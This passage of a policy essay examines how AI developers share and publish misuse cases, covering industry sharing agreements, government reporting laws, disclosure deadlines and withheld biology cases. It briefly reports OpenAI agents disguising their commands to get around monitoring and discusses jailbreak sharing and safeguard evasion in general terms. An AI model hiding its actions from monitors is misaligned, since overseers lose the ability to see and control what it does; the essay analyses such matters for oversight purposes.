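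Microsoft nevertheless changed the rules that July for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. A 2021 Chinese law requires anyone who identifies a flaw to report it to a ministry within 48 hours. If that requirement covers flaws a company learns about from a partner, a MAPP member could pass on Microsoft's secrets without any employee acting dishonestly.

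Affected members no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. In August 2025 Microsoft said it would send them only a general description, at the same time as the patch. Its current rules allow six hours' notice before the patch. Either way, customers who rely on those members may get protection later than everyone else.

The larger a group is, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking in a given year. A group of six has an 11% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>), while a group of 100 has an 87% chance. Larkspur could give every recipient a slightly different copy, perhaps with the examples in a different order. This would help it trace a leak to its source but wouldn't undo the leak.

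### Sharing between AI developers

The main group for AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that still has only six members. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information confidentially. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says members can share weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as the identity of people trying to manipulate a model; and evidence that models have dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking.

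The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company may use a competitor's jailbreak report to test and strengthen its own safeguards, but not to improve its products in other ways.

Many misuse cases seem to fall outside the agreement, because it defines a threat as an attempt to access or manipulate a model without authorization. If Larkspur's gang just asked for polite emails about unpaid invoices, it didn't need to manipulate the model. Propaganda written with ordinary prompts would also fit poorly. Hacking and biology cases fit much better. However, the Forum helped notify other companies about OpenAI's threat reports while it was preparing the agreement, so it may be more flexible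 in practice than the agreement's wording.

Little is known about how much information companies share this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, says members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Three months later, the Forum wrote that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no numbers and no examples of an attack that a member had stopped. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a published annual count of the reports shared and the accounts that companies banned because of them.

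Companies also share information directly with each other. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and Anthropic described the result publicly. In most other cases, readers learn only that a developer told its "partners", with no names or outcomes.

Jailbreaks need to be reported more widely than this because one prompt may work on many companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws to developers, security agencies and public databases. Eight of the 12 coordinated with other organizations in some way, but recipients did not pass reports on by default. Someone who found a widespread flaw therefore had to tell each developer separately, on forms with 7 to 53 fields. After consulting 49 experts at 32 organizations, Longpre and colleagues built a tool that sends one report to several recipients.

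Their survey also points to a kind of evidence that a developer may be unable to share, even in confidence. Possessing or sending sexual images of children is generally a crime, whatever the purpose. Only one of the 12 systems included any guidance on this for people submitting reports, so a well-meaning researcher could break the law by attaching such an image as proof.

The Forum plans to start sharing with frontier AI companies that aren't members. This would help because a gang banned by all six members can still move to another company's model. But the new recipients could leak the information, and some may have legal duties like those that worried Microsoft. The Forum could borrow MAPP's rule and ask applicants which governments can demand what they receive.

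### Government channels in the United States

The US government has announced several ways for companies to share information about AI security, but it is less clear whether they work. In January 2025, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), published a voluntary process for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. That summer, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a national AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber office.

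The new center was still in development the following winter. CISA's Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

In July 2026 the White House announced a different group, which would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share software flaws found by advanced AI (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Sharing these flaws may prevent attacks, but a company can report a flaw its model found in a hospital's software without mentioning anyone who misused the model.

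The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) had already criticized the clearinghouse that Trump's June order proposed. It argued that government-run clearinghouses don't deliver timely information that anyone can act on, and that fear of antitrust law is a poor excuse for companies not to share. US agencies have said for more than two decades that legitimate sharing about cybersecurity doesn't break antitrust law.

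Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, sees the legal position differently. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, he asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. Both views may have merit, since a company's lawyers can advise against sharing that a court would allow. Meserole also urged Congress to build on existing channels, including developers' private arrangements with the government, because new institutions take time to earn trust.

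The question was still open in late 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described a November 12 discussion about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. By then the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they share threat indicators, was close to expiring. THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) reported that the task force was also considering how AI developers should share information about safety incidents. CISA, the agency with the most relevant experience, was not on the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller (2026) that CISA's absence could make it harder to work with the operators of essential services.

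### When the law requires a report

Developers choose whether to use all of these channels. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also created duties to report, with different deadlines:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
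| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

A misuse case study rarely describes an event that SB 53 covers. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

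- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

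For most misuse, only the second could apply. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

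Larkspur's gang falls far short of this definition, since two people ran the fraud and the manufacturers lost $600,000, less than a thousandth of the threshold. GTG-1002 doesn't seem to qualify either, because people chose the targets and reviewed the results, and nobody has reported damage on that scale. The ShinyHunters affiliate comes closer on autonomy, since AI agents did nearly all the work, but the damage would still have to exceed $1 billion. In its biology cases, Anthropic described planning and research, not a weapon that had hurt anyone.

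The accidental break-in at Hugging Face may fit SB 53 better than any of these. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, which could count as deception to get around monitoring, but OpenAI could dispute whether this showed a greater catastrophic risk.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered unauthorized use of a model if that use gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A lawyer could have argued that GTG-1002 met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, so ordinary misuse probably falls outside it too.

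The EU's definition of a serious incident is the broadest. It covers any case in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. If Larkspur's manufacturers were in Europe, Larkspur could reasonably debate whether losing $600,000 was "serious harm to property".

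The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, adds deadlines that depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. The five-day category mentions cyberattacks, so it would probably cover an operation like GTG-1002 if it broke into European companies, but probably not a propaganda campaign that nobody read.

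All three laws focus on harm or severe danger, but developers often ban an account before they know what harm it did, so sharing most misuse cases is voluntary. The Forum thinks sharing near misses and less serious incidents should be voluntary, because too many mandatory reports would make the important ones harder to find. It also warns that companies will share less if what they tell each other can trigger a legal duty to report. These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports.

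SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports that doesn't identify the companies. The summary should at least show how many reports the office receives, which is more than the Forum has published.

The law's rules on redaction would be useful for case studies. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, and all developers have to publish a report on each new frontier model. They can remove material from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow, and keep the original text for five years.

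These rules don't cover a voluntary account of misuse. If Larkspur followed them anyway, it would write "we removed two server addresses because police are monitoring them" instead of leaving the addresses out without comment. Readers still couldn't see the addresses, but they would know what to ask for once the police had finished. Five years is much longer than Anthropic's 2025 default of 30 days for ordinary sessions.

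### What Congress learned about GTG-1002

Two weeks after Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, the House Homeland Security Committee asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared at a public hearing on December 17, 2025.

Unlike ordinary readers, members of Congress could question Anthropic directly. But anything Graham told them in an open hearing reached the public at the same time. It is unclear whether the committee also received logs, victims' names or indicators in private. Without evidence of such a briefing, there is no good reason to believe Congress could check the 80 to 90% figure better than outside researchers could.

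Meserole testified before one of the committee's subcommittees six months later. He cited published reports from Google and Anthropic to show that state-linked hackers were using AI agents, so this part of his testimony added no new evidence.

To check a case, a committee could ask for the transcript in a closed session and have a technical adviser read it. It could then tell the public which of the developer's claims the transcript supports.

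### Can a private recipient keep a developer honest?

The main objection to confidential disclosure is that the public has to trust two parties instead of one. In the GTG-1002 case, readers had to believe that Anthropic had shared its indicators and that the recipients would have objected to anything false. Anthropic's Jacob Klein didn't name the recipients, so journalists couldn't ask them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish summaries of information about the models they use internally, and disclose sensitive details confidentially to regulators and other trusted parties. They acknowledge that a regulator may dislike what it reads, but argue that developers benefit from finding out about problems early. This is probably true when the problem is a weak safeguard, but less obviously true when it is an exaggerated case study, because the developer may benefit from the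 exaggeration as long as nobody discovers it.

Defenders of confidential sharing can reply that naming the recipient makes a developer's claim to have shared information more believable, even if the recipient never comments, because few developers would risk a lie that the recipient could easily expose. If Anthropic had lied about giving Apple and Google details of the dating apps, for example, either company could have denied it.

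The reply is much weaker if the recipient can't speak. Under TLP:RED, a recipient can't tell anyone else that a developer's evidence was poor without permission from the developer. A nondisclosure agreement could have the same effect. Larkspur could solve this by agreeing in advance that every recipient may publish a short statement such as this:

> On April 3 we received 14 server addresses from Larkspur. We searched a year of our records and found matches for nine. We saw no evidence about who ran the servers or whether they used AI.

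The gang would learn little from the statement except that Larkspur had shared its addresses, and readers would learn which claim the recipient had checked. If police are still watching the servers, Larkspur should wait before allowing the statement.

Recipients also need a reason to speak up. The Forum's members are competitors, but they publish similar case studies and depend on one another for warnings, so a member might keep quiet about a rival's exaggeration. A government agency may want the developer to keep cooperating, or may welcome a frightening story about a foreign adversary. A victim has less reason to protect the developer, but it may want to hide how badly its own defenses failed.

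A false disclosure to a government can carry penalties that a false blog post doesn't. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is generally a crime. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large companies. Such rules deter lies more than they deter vague wording. They would do little to prevent Larkspur's claim that two people did the work of ten, because Larkspur could honestly believe its generous estimate.

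## Disclosure deadlines and delayed release

Details that a developer shares in confidence can be published later. In software security, people who find a flaw usually give the vendor a fixed number of days to patch it, then publish whether or not a patch exists. A similar promise to publish by a set date could make misuse case studies easier to believe. But software deadlines depend on a fix that makes the details mostly harmless, and many misuse techniques have no such fix.

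### From secrecy to deadlines

Until 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports, did not publicly disclose flaws that vendors had not fixed. The argument for this policy was that publishing an unfixed flaw tells attackers about it before users have a patch. Supporters of full disclosure replied that vendors would ignore a flaw until somebody embarrassed them. An October 2000 news story in the archives of Information Security News described well-known bug hunters who gave companies only a few hours' notice.

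That month, CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise. It would tell the vendor about a flaw first and publish the flaw 45 days later, with or without a patch. It would still withhold code that exploits the flaw, according to Government Technology. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already difficult for a large organization. It also argues that if nobody publishes responsibly, frustrated researchers will release the details themselves to force the vendor to act.

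Google (2010) made a similar case on behalf of users. It proposed a 60-day deadline for critical flaws, because after that users are better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it. Google extended the deadline to 90 days in 2015.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, applied the 90-day limit strictly. Before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, the team had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch.

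The deadlines probably caused much of the speedup in vendors' fixes, but there was no comparison group, and vendors may have become faster anyway. Some vendors also prioritized Project Zero's reports over reports without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

Willis (2021) announced that Project Zero would give users an extra 30 days to install patches. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor fixed a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. If the vendor had no fix by day 90, Project Zero usually published them that day.

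AI has now made these periods look too long. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) ended the extra 30 days on November 13, because attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter limits for flaws that Claude finds. Anthropic explained that other models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days.

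| Policy | Time before publication | If a patch comes early | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Negotiable | May publish sooner |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | No change | Google's separate policy |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | Details 45 days after the patch | 7 days |
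| Anthropic, reports from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |

These limits have exceptions. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, and longer for unusually complex repairs. Project Zero waited 216 days before disclosing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

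Vendors warned Project Zero that shortening the disclosure deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also expected that some companies, unable to meet the new deadline, would stop trying. Because of these concerns, Silvanovich phased in the change over more than a year.

The danger may be greater for the flaws Claude finds. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of those Anthropic disclosed by November 2. Many of those reports may be recent, and the new limits don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, so the final share patched should be higher. But if it stays near 12%, Anthropic will have to publish many unfixed flaws or grant many exceptions.

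### Announcing a flaw before describing it

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of giving much earlier public notice of flaws. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and product and gives the reporting date and disclosure deadline. The trial is meant to help companies that build their products from other companies' parts (Willis, 2025). For example, a phone maker can't ship a fix for a chip driver until the chip maker supplies one, and may not know to ask for it. The notice contains no technical details, to avoid helping attackers (Willis, 2025).

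The list has also made Google's own delays visible to outsiders. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six unfixed flaws that were past their deadline. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the team had reported three of those in March.

A list like this may reveal more than any single entry. About 25 of the open reports that day concerned the code that Apple's products use to read image files. An attacker could reasonably infer that this code is a good place to search, and AI has made searching much easier than it was when the trial began. Willis's reassurance was sound for one notice about a large product, but it is less sound when two dozen notices concern the same component.

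AI developers could use early notices for misuse cases, where the risk is usually smaller. Larkspur might announce in March:

> We have banned a group of accounts for invoice fraud against small manufacturers. We will publish our evidence by September 30.

The gang already knows that it has lost its accounts, and other criminals learn nothing useful from the notice. Readers can check in October whether the evidence appeared. If Larkspur posted a notice for every serious case, readers could also count the cases it later dropped, perhaps because the evidence turned out to be weak. Larkspur should delay the notice if police are preparing arrests and suspects whose accounts still work might recognize themselves.

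### How a deadline discourages exaggeration

Suppose Larkspur's staff are tempted to report losses of $600,000 when the log supports only $60,000. They risk little if nobody outside will ever see the log, but if they have promised to publish the payment records in September, they know that readers will find the difference. The promise also gives honest staff a reason to recheck their numbers. If Anthropic had set a date for releasing its request counts in the GTG-1002 case, someone might have caught the error "thousands of requests per second" before publication.

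This works only if the promise is specific. "More details will follow" commits Larkspur to nothing. Larkspur should list the documents it will release and the claim each one supports, and publish a hash of each so that it can't swap them later unnoticed. The deadline won't help readers check claims that the promised documents can't test. For example, if the log released in September omits the gang's earlier output, "two people did the work of ten" will be as hard to check as it was in March.

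The September date also gives the accused time to answer. CERT/CC publishes vendors' statements even when the vendors disagree with its assessment. A developer that accuses a named company could likewise send that company the evidence before publication and print the reply alongside it. This would work better in the distillation cases, where the accused are established companies, than in a case against an anonymous gang.

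In an AI misuse case, the developer makes the claim, holds the evidence and decides whether to keep its own disclosure deadline. Software deadlines mostly avoid this problem. When Project Zero finds a flaw in Samsung's software, for example, Samsung can't stop it from publishing.

Anthropic has missed its own deadline for disclosing software flaws. Nearly three weeks after the company launched its public ledger, VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed 10 findings that were past the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue reports of high and critical severity and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extra time may well have protected users. Outsiders could notice the delays because the ledger shows dates before it shows details.

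Larkspur could make its September 30 deadline harder to postpone by giving an outside examiner a sealed copy of the evidence and written permission to publish it on that date. Larkspur could then delay the release only by persuading the examiner, who would publish the new date and the reason.

### Patching a flaw and blocking misuse

Disclosure deadlines for software vulnerabilities are based on the assumption that the danger mostly ends when users install a patch. An account ban offers much less protection. The operator who gave virologists covert access to Claude returned within days of being banned. Alibaba was better prepared, and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of fraudulent accounts when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000.

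Stronger safeguards on one model can also push people toward another. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If Anthropic had treated the block on Fable as a fix and published the technique, it could have helped others attack the two models where the problem remained.

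Open-weight models make this worse. Their developers can release a safer version, but they can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Many computers also never get software patches, but their owners are usually potential victims and have a reason to update. A criminal who runs an open-weight model has good reason to keep the old version. In the MLCommons tests, well-known jailbreaks still drew more unsafe answers from the smaller open-weight models long after publication.

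Some misuse resembles a software flaw. DeepSeek and Moonshot recovered Claude's hidden reasoning through a weakness in how Anthropic's service carried it between sessions. Anthropic controls its servers, so it can repair the weakness for everyone at once, faster than most software companies can patch their customers' machines. The details would be much safer to publish once the weakness has been repaired and someone has checked that other companies' services don't share it.

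At the other extreme, the gang in Larkspur's case asked for polite emails about unpaid invoices. Larkspur can't block such requests without also refusing thousands of honest businesses, so a rule that delays publication until a fix exists would delay it forever. The delay is also unnecessary, because criminals can already write such emails.

Some techniques fall between these cases, and several developers could block them if they knew about them. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called on AI companies to tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum now handles some of this sharing for its six members, but most AI companies have no comparable arrangement.

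Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, was in scope in 90% of cases, harmful output in 45% and jailbreaking in 27%. These percentages describe at most a few dozen vendors, some of which have probably changed their policies since.

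A vendor that excludes misuse from its flaw program may still want to hear about it. The policy that Anthropic posted on HackerOne excludes problems with the content of a model's answers but gives a separate address for reporting jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues found that Google also has separate channels for content violations. These exclusions make some sense, because a security team can repair a leaking database but can't decide alone what a model should refuse. But they can leave a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak with no agreed timetable for a response. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

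A developer preparing a case study could therefore set the timetable itself. It could send the technique to every company whose model it had found vulnerable, wait 30 days, test the models again and publish only the result, such as "nine of twelve models now refuse." Readers would learn whether other companies had blocked the technique too, and attackers would not get the prompt. It would be safer not to name the three models that still comply, at least until their developers have had more time to fix them.

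### When each detail becomes safe to release

The details in a case study stay dangerous for very different lengths of time, so a single release date would be too late for some and too early for others. The periods below are rough judgments, since nobody has measured them for misuse cases.

| Detail | How long it may stay dangerous | Event that could trigger release | If the event doesn't come |
|---|---|---|---|
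| Infrastructure, such as server addresses | Days to weeks | Investigators stop watching the servers, or the attackers abandon them | Publish after 30 days unless police ask for more time |
| Account patterns, such as how the gang registered and paid | Months | The developer no longer relies on the pattern to catch anyone | Review after six months |
| Prompt wording | Months on hosted models, perhaps years on open-weight ones | The prompt fails in repeated tests on a published list of models | Test again every six months |
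| Method | Years, unless it is already public | A public tool or report already contains it, or a good defense is in wide use | Review every year |
| Subject knowledge, such as how to build a weapon | Possibly decades | Outside experts find that it adds nothing to what is easy to obtain | Keep it private |

Infrastructure comes first partly because delay does defenders so much harm. All the policies for software flaws allow faster publication when attackers are already using a flaw, and in a misuse case somebody has usually attempted the attack already. Larkspur should warn the manufacturers at once and give them the server addresses privately, even if police want the public list to wait. There is much less reason to hurry with the wording of a prompt, because a manufacturer can't do anything with it.

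Account patterns are useful to attackers only while the developer's checks depend on them. If Larkspur catches the gang because the gang always registers accounts in batches from the same email provider, publishing that pattern would show the gang what to change. Once Larkspur has a better check, or the gang has changed its habits anyway, Larkspur can publish the old pattern. Only the developer knows when this has happened, so an examiner should confirm it.

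The test for prompts has to include open-weight models, or a developer could declare that a prompt no longer works just because its own model refuses it. The test also has to include small variations, since a filter may block one exact wording and miss a slightly different one. A prompt that keeps working on an old open-weight model may never qualify for release, however many newer models refuse it. In that case the developer can publish the type of trick and its success rate, and let an examiner confirm the wording.

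Better AI will probably reduce how long it is useful to keep prompts and methods secret, because attackers can ask a model to invent them, as has happened with software flaws. It won't help anyone guess which servers the police are watching. A developer can release a detail early if somebody else publishes it first, which both Anthropic and Silvanovich allow for software flaws.

Tying release to an event fits the danger better than setting a date, but people can disagree about whether the event has happened. Project Zero's staff often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and this became unmanageable once AI helped them find several flaws a week in products where they used to find a few a year. The team still tracks fixes but now publishes by date alone.

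"The attackers have abandoned the servers" is at least as easy to dispute. Larkspur should therefore name the person who decides and set a date by which it must either publish or explain the delay. It can release infrastructure details automatically on that date, because old addresses do little harm. For prompts and methods, the date should only start a new review, since a technique that still works is just as dangerous after the deadline.

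## Biological cases, where key details are withheld

A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new virus that fast. Once a method for making a virus more contagious is public, nobody can withdraw it. Sometimes other scientists can work out what to try just from learning that an experiment worked.

Biological cases also give outsiders very little to check. Hackers leave malware and server addresses on their victims' networks, but a scientist planning an experiment has no victims yet, and any physical evidence is in a laboratory. The main evidence is therefore the transcript, which may contain the dangerous knowledge.

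Biologists had this problem before AI developers did. In two well-known disputes they withheld the details, and both times the decision turned out badly.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both projects.

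That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. The board feared the details could help people who wanted to do harm repeat the experiments (NIH, 2012). According to Asia Research News' *Comment*, the board also saw "clear benefits" in alerting the world to the threat. It wanted cuts even in Kawaoka's paper, although the virus in it was not highly pathogenic.

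Health officials in countries with infected birds still needed the details to check local samples for the same mutations. In NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government therefore promised a secure way to give the full text to people with a legitimate need.

Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the full text only with people who had a legitimate need for it. The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting about the papers in February 2012, and its report is among the official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013). The participants liked the idea in principle but concluded that national and international laws made it too complicated to arrange quickly. They did not agree on who would keep the full text or who would qualify to read it. In the United States, someone might have obtained the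 text through a freedom-of-information request, and export controls could apply to unpublished research. There were also many people with a legitimate need, spread over many countries, some of which had supplied the virus samples.

In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after more revision.

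The NIH director's statement, reproduced in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), lists what the board had considered: the authors' clarified manuscripts, the views of flu specialists, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and "relevant security information". Kawaoka gave a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He thought the board now understood how few mutations the viruses already in circulation would need, which made the findings more urgent for public health.

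The public could read the revised papers once they appeared but couldn't see the unpublished data or the security information, so the reversal depended on private evidence, just as the original advice had. Board member Michael Osterholm charged that NIH had slanted the March meeting's agenda. NIH denied it, according to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research center publishes. Outsiders had no good way to settle that dispute either.

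### The botulinum toxin that had an antidote

In 2013 Barash and Arnon, two researchers at California's public health department, reported a new type of botulinum toxin, a paralyzing poison that certain bacteria make. They had found it in a sample from a baby with botulism. It became type H, after the seven known types, A to G. Existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize it, so the researchers withheld its genetic sequence when they published their finding. This looked like an ideal case for secrecy, because the sequence might have helped someone make a poison with no antidote.

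But in 2015 Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that existing type A antitoxin completely neutralized the toxin, as did the products doctors already used to treat botulism. The toxin was a hybrid, with parts that resembled types A and F.

The sequence had stayed private for more than a year. Anyone who had it could see that the toxin resembled type A, which was a good reason to test the type A antitoxin again. Withholding the sequence probably delayed the correction, although other laboratories also needed the toxin itself to run the test. Meanwhile, doctors and emergency planners had reason to fear an untreatable toxin.

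Barash and Arnon's decision to withhold the sequence was reasonable if their test results were right. But the only evidence that it was too dangerous to publish came from their own laboratory. A developer that withholds a biological detail could avoid this mistake by asking a second group of specialists to check, in confidence, whether the detail is as dangerous as it seems.

### Anthropic's five cases

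Anthropic's biology chapter, from September 2026, describes five cases:

| Research | What Claude did, by Anthropic's account | Did the safeguards stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with the work planned at a military institute | Later edited the project's research materials and wrote much of the code that sent biology requests from the researchers' platform to more permissive models | They blocked the grant requests |
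| 2. How bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | They kept the work on two of the weakest models |
| 3. How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No |
| 4. Venom molecules, for new painkillers and other drugs | Helped build a catalog and a system for designing new molecules | Mostly not |
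| 5. Redesigned toxins for a national research program | Helped with several projects and co-wrote progress reports | Mostly not |

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Anthropic reported that its safety filter had stopped every request tied to that grant application. But most news stories about "blocked" research did not mention that Claude had helped with all five projects in some way. The physician Gounder (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic had "blocked five concerning chats", although the last three projects went ahead with little or no interference.

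Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the institutions, the countries, and "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved." It didn't follow this rule strictly. It named chikungunya and bird flu, gave the virus group in the third case, and described some of the research aims. In the fifth case, it didn't name the bacterial toxin or the virus whose protein the scientist studied, but it said the virus is on a WHO priority list.

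It was more careful about countries. Elsewhere in the same publication, case numbers begin with 1 for Chinese groups and 2 for Russian groups, but the biology cases have no numbers. Readers can still narrow the list of possible countries, because Anthropic's terms exclude only a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams.

Readers can check only the background, such as the symptoms of chikungunya or the death rate among people with confirmed bird flu, and none of the six kinds of claim in a case study. No public evidence shows that the grant applications exist or that the first institute is military. Readers also have to take Anthropic's word that the bird flu researcher's group probably had physical access to the virus and that Claude's help to the researcher was mainly clerical. Anthropic published domains and a server address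 for its dating-app case, but no indicators for the platforms that gave these scientists access to Claude.

Naming the viruses did help outside experts. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens were all current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. He could not have made that point if Anthropic had written only "a dangerous virus". His point is probably less sound for the fifth case, where the agents are unnamed. Publishing the names gave attackers almost no help, because scientists have studied these viruses openly for decades.

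### Dual-use research and intent to harm

All five projects were *dual-use* research, meaning the results could help treat disease or cause it. Anthropic treated the scientists' intent as a separate question and did not claim they meant harm. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein said of the chikungunya case, as quoted by Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic said the bans in the last two cases were for breaking its regional restrictions, a violation it could establish without knowing anyone's intentions.

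The third case shows that the subject of the research reveals little on its own. The applicant wanted to find viral genes that shut down an immune defense, and to confirm that deleting one weakened the virus. Anthropic correctly pointed out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to shut down that defense, but the applicant's stated plan was to weaken the virus.

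Anthropic also relied on signs of concealment, such as anonymous email addresses and American servers that hid the user's location. These are poor evidence of intent because Claude isn't available in these countries, so anyone there who uses it, whether for vaccine or weapons research, has to hide their location or go through someone who does. In the third case, the anonymous account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, and the scientist may not have known how the service reached Claude. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European counterparts.

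The regional ban doesn't explain why the scientist in the fifth case told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in progress reports. The instruction could be a sign of secret weapons work, or the scientist may have wanted to keep unpublished results from an American company.

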